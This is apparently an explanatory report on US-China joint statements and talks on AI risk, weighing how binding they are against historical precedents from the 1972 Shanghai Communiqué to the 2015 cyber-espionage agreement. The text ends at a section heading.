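# US-China joint statements on AI risk: the record since 1972 and the prospects

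## What a joint statement is and when it means something

Since 2023 the United States and China have signed some common texts on the dangers of AI, and their officials have met for direct talks about it. In the strict sense, a joint statement is a single text that both governments publish as their common position. It normally has no legal force. Newspapers use the phrase more loosely, for anything from a declaration with dozens of signatories to a remark on television, and these commit a government to very different degrees.

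One recent case shows the difficulty. President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relayed the Chinese account, in which Xi asked that AI always remain under human control but which included no rule about military operations. The evidence that China agreed to such a rule is therefore Bessent's own account.

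### Five forms of agreement

The forms below run from the most binding to the least.

| Form | What exists on paper | What a government risks by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | One ratified text | Its legal standing, and a reputation it staked in public |
| Joint statement | One text that both governments publish | Its reputation: anyone can quote its own words back at it |
| Multilateral declaration | One text with many signatories | Somewhat less, since the wording had to suit everyone |
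| Parallel readouts | Two texts, one from each government | Only what its own text contains |
| Reported understanding | No published text, only one side's spoken account | Very little: the other side can deny it or ignore it |

A treaty stands at the top because of what a government puts behind it. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, describes treaties as a device for making promises credible, in which states stake their national reputation on keeping their word. An American president also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. (Presidents can sign "executive agreements" without that vote, though a 1972 law obliges them to notify Congress.)

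The legal force of agreements less formal than treaties is unclear. Lipson notes that international law treats virtually every commitment between states as binding, even a spoken one from a lower-level office, but no court could enforce most of them. In practice, diplomats use "shall" to signal a legal duty and "will" or "intend to" to signal a political one. Scholars often grade agreements by how strongly they oblige, how precisely they describe the required conduct, and how far they let a third party, such as a court, interpret them. A joint statement creates little or no legal obligation and gives no third party that role, so precision is the only one of the three that its drafters can freely add. Precision is therefore worth checking when two governments want credit for an agreement.

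Parallel readouts can come close to a joint statement, and the points they share are the safest guide to what both sides accepted. After President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House wrote that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. But readouts can also differ. Kurtenbach (2025), in *Trump boasts after ‘amazing’ meeting with Xi*, contrasted Trump's delight at his talks with Xi in South Korea with Chinese hints that the trade deal was unfinished. Usually the two accounts overlap in part. In September 2026 both governments reported that they would set up an incident channel, an agreed line for warning each other of serious events involving AI. It was the White House that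 reported that the leaders had also agreed on Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

A reported understanding has no second text to compare. On the day Bessent spoke to CNBC, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details about what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

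### Why governments choose texts that do not bind

Governments choose informal agreements partly to save time. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, took seven, and the Senate never ratified it. An informal agreement doesn't need ratification. It also lets governments hide concessions. Lipson gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States quietly told the Soviet Union that it expected to remove US missiles from Turkey, which limited the damage to its reputation. Governments can also revise or abandon an informal agreement more easily when circumstances change.

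All of this applies even more strongly to AI. A text that took seven years to negotiate would govern systems no longer in use. Neither government knows which capabilities will matter most in two years, so each has reason to avoid fixed obligations. Both also want to keep foreign inspectors out of their laboratories. Informal arrangements also let states adjust to differences in power that they could not acknowledge formally, a motive that Koremenos (2014) takes from the legal scholar Cogan. Trump says that the United States leads China in AI by at least a year, and it is hard to imagine Xi signing a treaty based on that claim.

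The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose soft law, or leave out monitoring and dispute resolution, even though these choices make their promises less credible.

Still, a signed agreement can mean little, and states sometimes keep informal promises. Lipson's notes contain an example of each. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, a vague text on how the superpowers would conduct their relations. It seemed to show that Washington accepted the Soviet position on competition in other regions, which it never had. The political scientist Alexander George called this a "pseudoagreement". In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the unratified SALT II treaty if the Soviets showed the same restraint. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty and kept attacking it as president, but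 the United States did not exceed the treaty's total limits on strategic weapons until December 1986, a year after it would have expired. In the meantime Reagan accused Moscow of violations, which Moscow denied while making accusations of its own. The most likely reason for the difference is that SALT II set numerical limits, and each side could count much of what the other had built.

### Cheap talk

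Economists and political scientists call a message cheap talk when sending it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still carry information. If two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and one waves the other across, nobody can enforce the wave, but the other driver can believe it because neither wants a crash. A used-car dealer's assurance that the engine is sound is also cheap talk, but it tells the buyer almost nothing, because a dealer with a bad engine would say the same.

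In *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, Verdier describes a government that sincerely wants to cooperate but doesn't know whether its partner does too or would gain by cheating no matter what the other side does. Formal agreements help it tell the difference, because a government shows it is serious by taking on the burden of negotiation and ratification, or by accepting a commitment that will be burdensome later. Informal deals avoid those burdens, so they don't provide that evidence of seriousness.

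Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants software to start a nuclear war, so each can believe the other when it says so. A promise to slow the training of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability, is much less credible, because each side would like the other to slow down and could make the promise whatever it planned to do.

### A working standard

A statement is meaningful, on the standard used here, when it meets four conditions:

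1. Both governments publish the same commitment.
2. Some conduct would break it.
3. It asks for something that a side might not do anyway.
4. Outsiders can check whether the two sides keep it.

Scholars of international relations have long complained that many agreements merely record what the signatories would have done anyway. Requiring a joint statement to contain something new addresses that complaint.

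Two invented sentences show how the test works. Here is a vague one:

> The two sides will strengthen communication on artificial intelligence so that its development remains safe and beneficial to humanity.

Both governments could readily publish a pledge to "strengthen communication" and keep AI safe and beneficial. They already describe their AI policies as safe and beneficial, so the pledge would require nothing new of them. It is also hard to think of anything that would break it, and an outsider would have nothing to measure. A single phone call would count as strengthening communication, and a government that made no call could point to a conference.

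Now a precise one:

> From 1 March 2027, each government will notify the other within 48 hours of confirming that an AI system under its jurisdiction has entered computer networks in the other country without authorisation, and will publish every quarter the number of notices it has sent and received.

A government that is still silent on the third day has broken this commitment. The commitment also requires something governments would rather not do, because a notice embarrasses the sender and may reveal what its systems can do. Outsiders can compare the number of notices Washington reports sending with the number Beijing reports receiving. The word "confirming" is a weakness, because a government that prefers not to know can put off the investigation. Matching totals also would not expose an incident that neither side had recorded. Real texts will rarely meet every condition fully, and how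 far a text meets the conditions is often more informative than whether it passes or fails.

There is a serious argument that the standard is too strict. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that specialists exchange testing methods regularly while each government acts for its own reasons, without bargaining over AI safety. They offer the 2024 language on nuclear weapons as a possible model. In their reading, neither government's policy depended on the other's, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such a text doesn't meet the requirement for something new, but it may still be useful.

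A joint statement gives officials a mandate. An official who wants to call a counterpart in the other capital can cite the leaders' words. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that working teams on both sides should now communicate more to put the leaders' understandings into practice. A published text also makes it awkward for a government to deny later what it agreed to. A government that has endorsed human control over nuclear weapons would have to explain itself if it automated the decision to use them.

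A joint statement also gives both sides a shared reference point, which is valuable but can be used against either of them. After the leaders' May 2026 summit in Beijing, a commentator quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan, a Decent Peace at the Trump-Xi Summit* warned that China could present American moves to address industrial overcapacity or deter conflict as violations of the new frame for the relationship. By September the White House was using the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability" in its own fact sheet, which is quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If the two governments understand that phrase differently, the problem with the Basic Principles will recur.

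The mandate is the easiest of these claimed benefits to test, because it only requires checking whether officials met afterwards. The effect on denial is the hardest, because people outside a government can't see which policies it quietly dropped.

### Three risks

The texts and talks between the two governments concern three dangers, and the prospects for agreement differ with each.

Misuse means people using AI to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. After the May summit, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The two governments' interests overlap on criminals and terrorists, but far less on hacking by states, and Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A pledge against misuse would therefore require little of either government unless it covered their own agencies.

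Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. People inside AI companies worry about this too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people. The two governments can swap testing methods without giving up much, but slowing development would be a much bigger sacrifice. Trump ruled that out in September, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

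The last danger is military escalation, in which AI speeds up or distorts decisions in a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to act faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. He also conceded that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or prolong a war, which makes a rule hard to draft. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

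"Human control" can refer to either of the last two dangers. Xi's published wish that AI remain under human control could mean that engineers can always switch a system off, that officers make the decision to fire, or both. MacCarthy and Schonander would add unreliability to the agenda, such as defective code or mistaken advice that damages critical infrastructure.

### Who speaks for each government

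The White House publishes the official fact sheets, and the president adds unscripted remarks. The Treasury has become the main public voice on the AI talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The State Department handles diplomacy in general and helped lead the American team at the first AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. The Commerce Department runs export controls, which require a licence to sell Chinese buyers advanced chips, chipmaking tools or access to computing power.

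These offices do not always agree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. The Treasury and the State Department also helped to draft the chip restrictions of November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent therefore speaks for cooperation on AI safety while running a department that helped to tighten the controls. He also has no authority over the armed forces, so the president would have to pass any rule on military AI to the Pentagon before it changed anything.

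In Beijing, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes and interprets the readouts. Hours after the May 2026 summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a briefing on what the ministry presented as the results (*Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, 2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy and represented China at the first international AI safety summit, in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes rules for chatbots and other AI services open to the public. He Lifeng, the vice-premier for the economy, led the Chinese side in the 2025 trade talks. His portfolio matters because the two countries' economic teams have also taken up AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the September exchanges within consultations on economic and trade issues.

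The choice of delegates can decide what a meeting achieves. MacCarthy and Schonander write that at Geneva the Americans brought technical experts, the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In July 2026 the two writers passed on a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, to the next round. He would bring authority, but they feared he would also make a technical exchange political.

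## Agreements on technology and security, 1972 to 2014

### The Shanghai Communiqué

When Richard Nixon landed in Beijing in February 1972, the United States still recognised the government on Taiwan as the government of China, and American forces were fighting an ally of Beijing's in Vietnam. The two countries had no embassies in each other's capitals. Within a week they were able to publish a joint statement by including their disagreements in the text.

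Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, began outlining the text with Premier Zhou Enlai in July 1971. He finished it during Nixon's visit, mostly in late-night meetings with the vice foreign minister, Qiao Guanhua, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Shanghai Communiqué* (2010). The unusual format came from a trip Kissinger made in October 1971. The Office of the Historian's *American and Chinese Drafts of the Joint Communiqué* includes a first American draft from the evening of 22 October. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that Zhou, on Mao Zedong's orders, rejected the American approach. Zhou argued that a text that pretended to harmony would look untruthful, so each side should state its own position. Kissinger was taken aback, but then saw that this format would let America's allies read for themselves that he had not bargained away their interests.

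The *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972) sets out the two sides' differences before their common points. The United States supports individual freedom, China declares that "the people want revolution", and the two back opposing peace plans for Vietnam. Both governments then say that they wish to reduce the danger of international military conflict, will not seek "hegemony" in the Asia-Pacific region (a word aimed at the Soviet Union at the time), and will encourage trade and exchanges in science, technology, culture, sport and journalism. They differ again on Taiwan. The United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the strait maintain that there is one China, and it "does not challenge that position". Acknowledging a view is not quite the same as sharing it, and diplomats have argued about the verb ever since.

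An ordinary communiqué needs wording that both sides accept on every subject it mentions, and the United States and China had no such wording on Vietnam. The Shanghai Communiqué set out each side's positions separately, so their worst dispute did not block agreement on the rest. This also made the common points more believable, since two governments willing to publish their disagreements had less reason to invent agreements. Three months later, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles, which hid a disagreement that would have been made public under the Shanghai format.

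Little in the communiqué would meet the four conditions for a meaningful statement set out earlier, because it is hard to say what conduct would have broken most of it. But it did give people a mandate for scientific contact. Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* recounts that the head of Beijing's Institute of Atomic Energy visited the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in November 1972, and that Chinese scientists came regularly to American national laboratories from 1973.

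### The science and technology agreement

On 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries opened full diplomatic relations, Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology, the first major agreement between the two governments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as an umbrella agreement. Agencies sign their own protocols under it (about 30, with some 40 further sub-agreements) on subjects from agriculture to nuclear fusion, and the agreement itself commits neither government to any particular project. A joint commission, led by the White House science office and China's Ministry of Science and Technology, is supposed to meet every year. Results are public unless the partners agree otherwise.

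CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the agreement with major breakthroughs in health, environmental technology and palaeontology. The best-known example is a trial of folic acid among almost 250,000 Chinese women, more volunteers than any American city could have supplied. American and Chinese researchers published the results in 1999, showing that a cheap daily pill prevents many cases of spina bifida and related birth defects.

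American complaints grew as China caught up. The Congressional Research Service says that China reportedly withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines, and that in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2017 American patent officials counted more than 400 Chinese patents from joint projects that had earned the American partners nothing. Student exchange was also lopsided, with about 124,000 graduate students from China in the United States in 2023 and 469 American students in China.

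Still, the two governments kept renewing the agreement, roughly every five years. The first Trump administration renewed it in 2018 with new terms on intellectual property. When it next came due, in August 2023, the Biden administration agreed to two six-month extensions during negotiations, and then the agreement lapsed. On 13 December 2024 the two sides signed a five-year renewal. China's State Council dates the renewal from 27 August 2024, the day the old agreement ran out, so formally there was no gap.

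The renewed agreement is much narrower. A State Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that it covers government-to-government basic research, with earthquake sensor data as an example, and the department said it "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". Those technologies include AI and quantum computing, according to The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. American agencies must also clear technology projects with the rest of the government in advance, and new clauses govern data. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, calls the agreement a weak bridge but better than none. It objects that the agreement no longer covers private researchers, who are often more exposed than officials when political relations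 worsen.

The same article found a mismatch between the English and Chinese versions of the text. The English version makes joint work subject to each country's "regulations", but the Chinese version uses a word for a lower class of rule. That wording could let a ministry use a minor decree to bring back ownership terms that China had dropped in 2019 under American pressure.

In the renewal, the two governments excluded AI from the one scientific framework they had maintained for 45 years. They would need another legal basis to test models together.

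### The nuclear laboratories

The proposal that American and Chinese specialists exchange methods for testing AI has a close precedent: the two countries' nuclear scientists tried to cooperate on safety while both sides kept building weapons. Hecker (2026) recounts these efforts as a participant in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. He directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997.

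The contact began in January 1979, when Hecker's predecessor Harold Agnew met a Chinese physicist at a reception in Washington and described his own field as "defense science". Agnew did not know that the physicist, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's bomb. An invitation followed, and in 1982 Agnew became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. He came home with rock samples and a request from Chinese specialists for help with permissive action links, the electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a warhead without authority. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it.

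Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, since a lock on a Chinese warhead protects Americans too. But the department's position has some merit, because a weapon that is safer to handle is also easier to deploy, so a government that helps a rival make its weapons safer may also help it deploy them. The same concern applies to any exchange of AI safety techniques that would also make a model more reliable in military use.

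Less sensitive work went ahead. After China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, American laboratories began to train Chinese specialists in safeguards, which are measures to track nuclear material so that none can be removed unnoticed. By July 1994, five of these specialists had completed long stays in the United States. They went on to set up systems to account for nuclear material at China's two nuclear power plants.

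Hecker wanted to extend this to the weapons complex. The Soviet Union's recent collapse had left vast amounts of material poorly guarded, and he feared something similar in China. On his first visit, in March 1994, he found lax or non-existent safety and security practices at a civilian institute in Beijing. In a letter that July, the State Department authorised exchanges between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces the programme to that letter. Prindle managed the China work at Sandia, another of the laboratories. Hecker says it "wasn't quite that simple" and credits more than a decade of earlier visits. The letter made the programme legal, but few people would have been available to run it without those visits.

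Hecker had hoped to start with basic science, where scientists build trust most easily, but the State Department confined the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised it. They had some reason to be cautious. In October 1994, while Hecker's team was touring the weapons centre at Mianyang as guests of its director, the centre carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur, which the hosts did not mention.

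Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The programme's most important event, and nearly its last, was a week in Beijing in June 1998, when the partners showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to combine American methods into a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

A House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, was by then investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 it widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had brought evidence to a CIA office in Taiwan that China held details of the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons. The committee gave the classified report to the government in January 1999, and *The New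 York Times* put the story on its front page in March. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped and have not resumed.

Hecker denies that the exchange programme was to blame for any leak, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a rebuttal from within the laboratories, argues that elaborate controls on contact were in place from the start. The dates support this defence better than those assurances do. The informant produced his documents in 1995, before the workshops began, so the joint projects cannot have been the source. The visits of the 1980s are harder to rule out. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence, found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and had probably used it to inform its own designs.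 The panel also urged the government to weigh the value of the laboratory contacts before giving them up, but Congress ignored this advice.

The attempt to revive the cooperation failed over the wording of one sentence. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons centre, told Hecker that he favoured resuming, but a senior general, Qian Shaojun, first wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because that would have contradicted the Cox Report. Qian would not give way either. Chinese newspapers had repeated the accusations, and the scientists who had built China's bomb found that even relatives now took them for thieves. Barack Obama endorsed renewed exchanges as a candidate,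 but his administration did not provide the statement either.

Meanwhile, the Chinese weapons institutes continued an exchange with their Russian counterparts that had begun in the early 1990s and was still running in 2020. Hecker found little evidence in the Russian sources that the partners discussed security or safeguards, the subjects Washington had cared about.

### The pledge not to target each other

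In the same month as the Beijing demonstration, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that neither country would aim its strategic nuclear missiles at the other. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) lists the pledge first among the security results. On the Chinese side, Beijing Review (2009) also reports that the presidents agreed at the summit not to target each other with the weapons "under their respective control".

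Nobody could verify the 1998 agreement between the United States and China not to target missiles at each other, because a missile's target is stored as data in its guidance system, which satellites cannot see. Crews can also load new coordinates within minutes. *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) had called such an agreement essentially symbolic two weeks before the leaders announced it. The agreement also changed nothing for the United States, because the Pentagon had not aimed its missiles at any country since a similar deal with Russia in 1994.

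Diamond reported in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that Clinton said the pledge would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. That overstates its effect. The real argument for the pledge is that a missile launched by accident is less likely to hit a city if it has no target loaded. This benefit depends on both sides keeping their missiles untargeted in peacetime, and each has some reason to do so whatever the other does.

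Beijing had long refused to discuss targeting unless Washington also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1998 it dropped that condition, and Clinton told reporters that the American position on first use had not changed. Jiang may have wanted a successful summit more than he wanted the promise. The agreement's wording was also unclear. According to The White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), a journalist asked whether "under their respective control" excluded American weapons at NATO bases in Europe. Berger said it meant all missiles under US control and declined to elaborate. When a reporter raised the phrase again, he offered to discuss it later.

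In November 2009 Obama and Hu Jintao reaffirmed the pledge in a joint statement (Beijing Review, 2009). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear risk, welcomed this as a change of course. The group said the Bush administration had decided in 2002 to aim weapons at China again, according to *China, U.S. Remove Each Other From Nuclear Crosshairs* (Global Security Newswire, 2009). If so, the United States had abandoned the pledge for seven years without any visible consequence.

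### Guarding and converting nuclear material

The civilian side of nuclear cooperation recovered. The Chinese government had cut all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories after the Cox Report, but in January 2004 the two governments agreed to work together against nuclear terrorism, and in 2005 Los Alamos led another demonstration in Beijing. Hecker's Chinese colleagues had at first told him that nuclear terrorism was a foreign problem, but the approach of the 2008 Olympics helped change their minds. Near the Olympic venues, American and Chinese teams improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive sources totalling seven million curies. They also removed thousands of smaller sources from other sites.

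At the first Nuclear Security Summit, in 2010, China and other countries promised to build training centres. In January 2011 Obama and Hu agreed to build China's centre together. It opened in Beijing's Fangshan district in March 2016 and teaches guards and technicians from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smuggling. Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, doubts that the two governments could build such a place today. In July 2026 the centre hosted a Track II dialogue, a meeting of experts who do not speak for their governments. The American and Chinese participants agreed that humans must stay involved wherever nuclear facilities use AI to make decisions.

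Replacing weapons-grade fuel in research reactors was even more technical work. China had designed a small research reactor, the Miniature Neutron Source Reactor, and supplied it to Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Each ran on about a kilogram of uranium enriched to roughly 90 per cent, the grade used in bombs. A single core held too little uranium for a weapon, but the reactors were in universities and research institutes with modest security. American and Chinese engineers worked out how to run the reactor on low-enriched fuel, and China converted its own prototype near Beijing in 2016. Ghana's reactor followed in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018, and the old fuel from both went back to China.

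The reactor conversions come closer to a meaningful commitment than any other arrangement in this period. Obama and Xi mentioned the work in a joint statement on nuclear security in March 2016. The International Atomic Energy Agency took part and could confirm whether a reactor still had its old core. But neither government had to give up anything it valued, because the uranium at risk was in third countries and no country's deterrent depended on it.

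Nuclear trade fared worse. In 2018 the first Trump administration sharply restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing theft of technology and the risk of military use, and ended most of the commercial partnerships. China's system of export controls survived, and Pan notes the irony that China now uses it to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths. China built the system in the 1990s, under American pressure and with American training, so that it would stop selling sensitive goods to countries such as Pakistan.

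### Hotlines

In May 1998 Clinton and Jiang opened a direct telephone link between their offices. That July the two militaries were due to hold their first annual meeting on safety at sea and in the air, under an agreement signed earlier in the year. In 2008 the defence ministries added their own line, on which officials have to request a call and arrange a time. In November 2014 Obama and Xi announced two further understandings. The first provided for each military to notify the other of major activities. The second set out rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly, such as keeping a safe distance and answering the radio. An annex on encounters between aircraft followed in 2015, and all of these arrangements were voluntary.

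The first crisis to test the leaders' link came within a year. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, killing three Chinese journalists. Clinton said the bombing was a mistake and tried to telephone Jiang, who would not speak to him for a week.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres off the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The badly damaged American plane made an emergency landing without permission at a Chinese air base, where the authorities detained its 24 crew. American diplomats and commanders phoned their Chinese contacts but got no answer for hours, and the calls did little to resolve the dispute. China released the crew after 11 days, once the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had negotiated a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry"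 for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China rejected the US claim that it was a spy balloon and said it was a weather balloon. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing refused. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman later said that the United States, by attacking the balloon, had failed to create the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

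McKeon and Melamed note in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that the United States and China, unlike the United States and Russia, have almost no tradition of negotiating on strategic matters. Chinese officials tend to regard military contact as something that good relations make possible, and that Beijing can withdraw in protest. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between military commanders and the annual maritime safety meetings. American officials find this hard to understand, because the Cuban missile crisis taught Washington that rivals most need to talk when relations are at their worst.

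Beijing also has a strategic objection. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, but Chinese forces rarely patrol close to America's. A reliable way to defuse accidents would make the American patrols safer, which Chinese analysts have compared to giving a reckless driver a seat belt. The weaker side in a confrontation may prefer that the stronger side feel some uncertainty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) made a related point about a proposed channel for arms control notifications. Joining it would mean accepting that transparency can have value, which China had not yet done.

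The third explanation is institutional. A Chinese officer who answers the telephone before the party leadership has settled its position may say something he has no authority to say, so it is safer for him not to answer.

The remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. If officers lack authority, the two sides can agree in advance who may answer and what they may say, but better procedures will not help if silence is a deliberate signal. The hours of silence in 2001 suggest an organisation that had not yet decided how to respond. The refusal in 2023 was deliberate, and Beijing gave its reason. The incident channel for AI that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 could fail for either reason.

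The rules of behaviour have a mixed record. Most encounters at sea pass without trouble, and sailors on both sides have reason to avoid a collision. But in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the USS *Decatur* near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The rules work when both crews want to pass safely, but those interceptions were meant to frighten the American crews away.

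### What lasted

Longevity alone is a poor measure of an agreement's success. The 1998 promise not to target each other has survived on paper partly because nobody can tell whether either side is keeping it. Among the agreements that required action, the ones that lasted gave specialists routine work with results they could use at home, such as a vaccine study or a safer reactor. That work continued without ministers' attention, whereas a hotline usually sits idle and depends on a political decision when it is needed.

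Cooperation also lasted better when it was less closely tied to weapons. The Cox Report permanently ended the exchanges between weapons laboratories but only interrupted the civilian ones, although many of the techniques were the same. The science agreement also benefited from having an expiry date. Its critics had a chance to change it every five years, and in 2024 they could narrow it without ending it.

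A less encouraging explanation for the good years is that, for most of this period, China was learning from the United States. It wanted American methods badly enough to open its test site to visitors, and Washington was so far ahead that it saw little risk in teaching them. As the gap closed, American officials saw more risk in each exchange and narrowed the terms. The United States has no comparable lead in AI, and AI's civilian and military uses are hard to separate. In 2015 the two governments attempted something harder, an agreement on commercial cyber-espionage that called for restraint from hackers who work in secret.

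## The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-espionage

At the White House on 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own country's businesses. This is the closest precedent between the two countries for a joint statement on AI, because the promise had no legal force and concerned a digital technology that each side uses in secret. But outsiders had some way to tell whether the hacking stopped, because hacked companies often hire private investigators.

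### Charges, stolen files and the threat of sanctions

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking five companies and a steelworkers' union. These were the first criminal charges against known state hackers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. To show a commercial motive, prosecutors alleged that one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building nuclear plants in China and negotiating terms with a state-owned firm there. Another allegedly took cost figures and lawyers' correspondence from SolarWorld, a solar manufacturer, around the time the US Commerce Department found that its Chinese competitors were selling below fair value. Prosecutors also alleged that the officers' unit lent a programmer to a state-owned company to build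 a "secret" database about the iron and steel industries. The officers stayed in China, so no court has tested the allegations.

In the summer of 2015 the US government disclosed a much larger theft. Hackers had taken background-check files from its personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management, affecting 21.5 million people, according to Federal News Network's *21.5 million people impacted by breach of OPM's background investigation databases*. Some files held fingerprints and notes from investigators' interviews. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect, though GovLoop reported that other officials declined to do so. The theft hardened opinion in Washington, but it was ordinary espionage. Intelligence services want such files to identify and recruit foreign officials, and American agencies look for the same kind of information abroad.

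Obama could also threaten sanctions. In April 2015 he had signed an order that let the government freeze the property of foreign hackers and those who profited from them. At the end of August, weeks before Xi's first state visit, Fortune (2015) relayed a *Washington Post* report that the administration was debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals. Xi sent his domestic security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington, where he and senior American officials talked through the night of 11 September. The administration then put the sanctions on hold. Hackett (2015), in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*, relayed two anonymous accounts of why, one saying that the two sides had reached "substantial agreement" and the other that they had merely decided not to spoil the visit. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September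 2015 State Visit* records that on 16 September Obama was still calling the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop".

### What the two presidents promised

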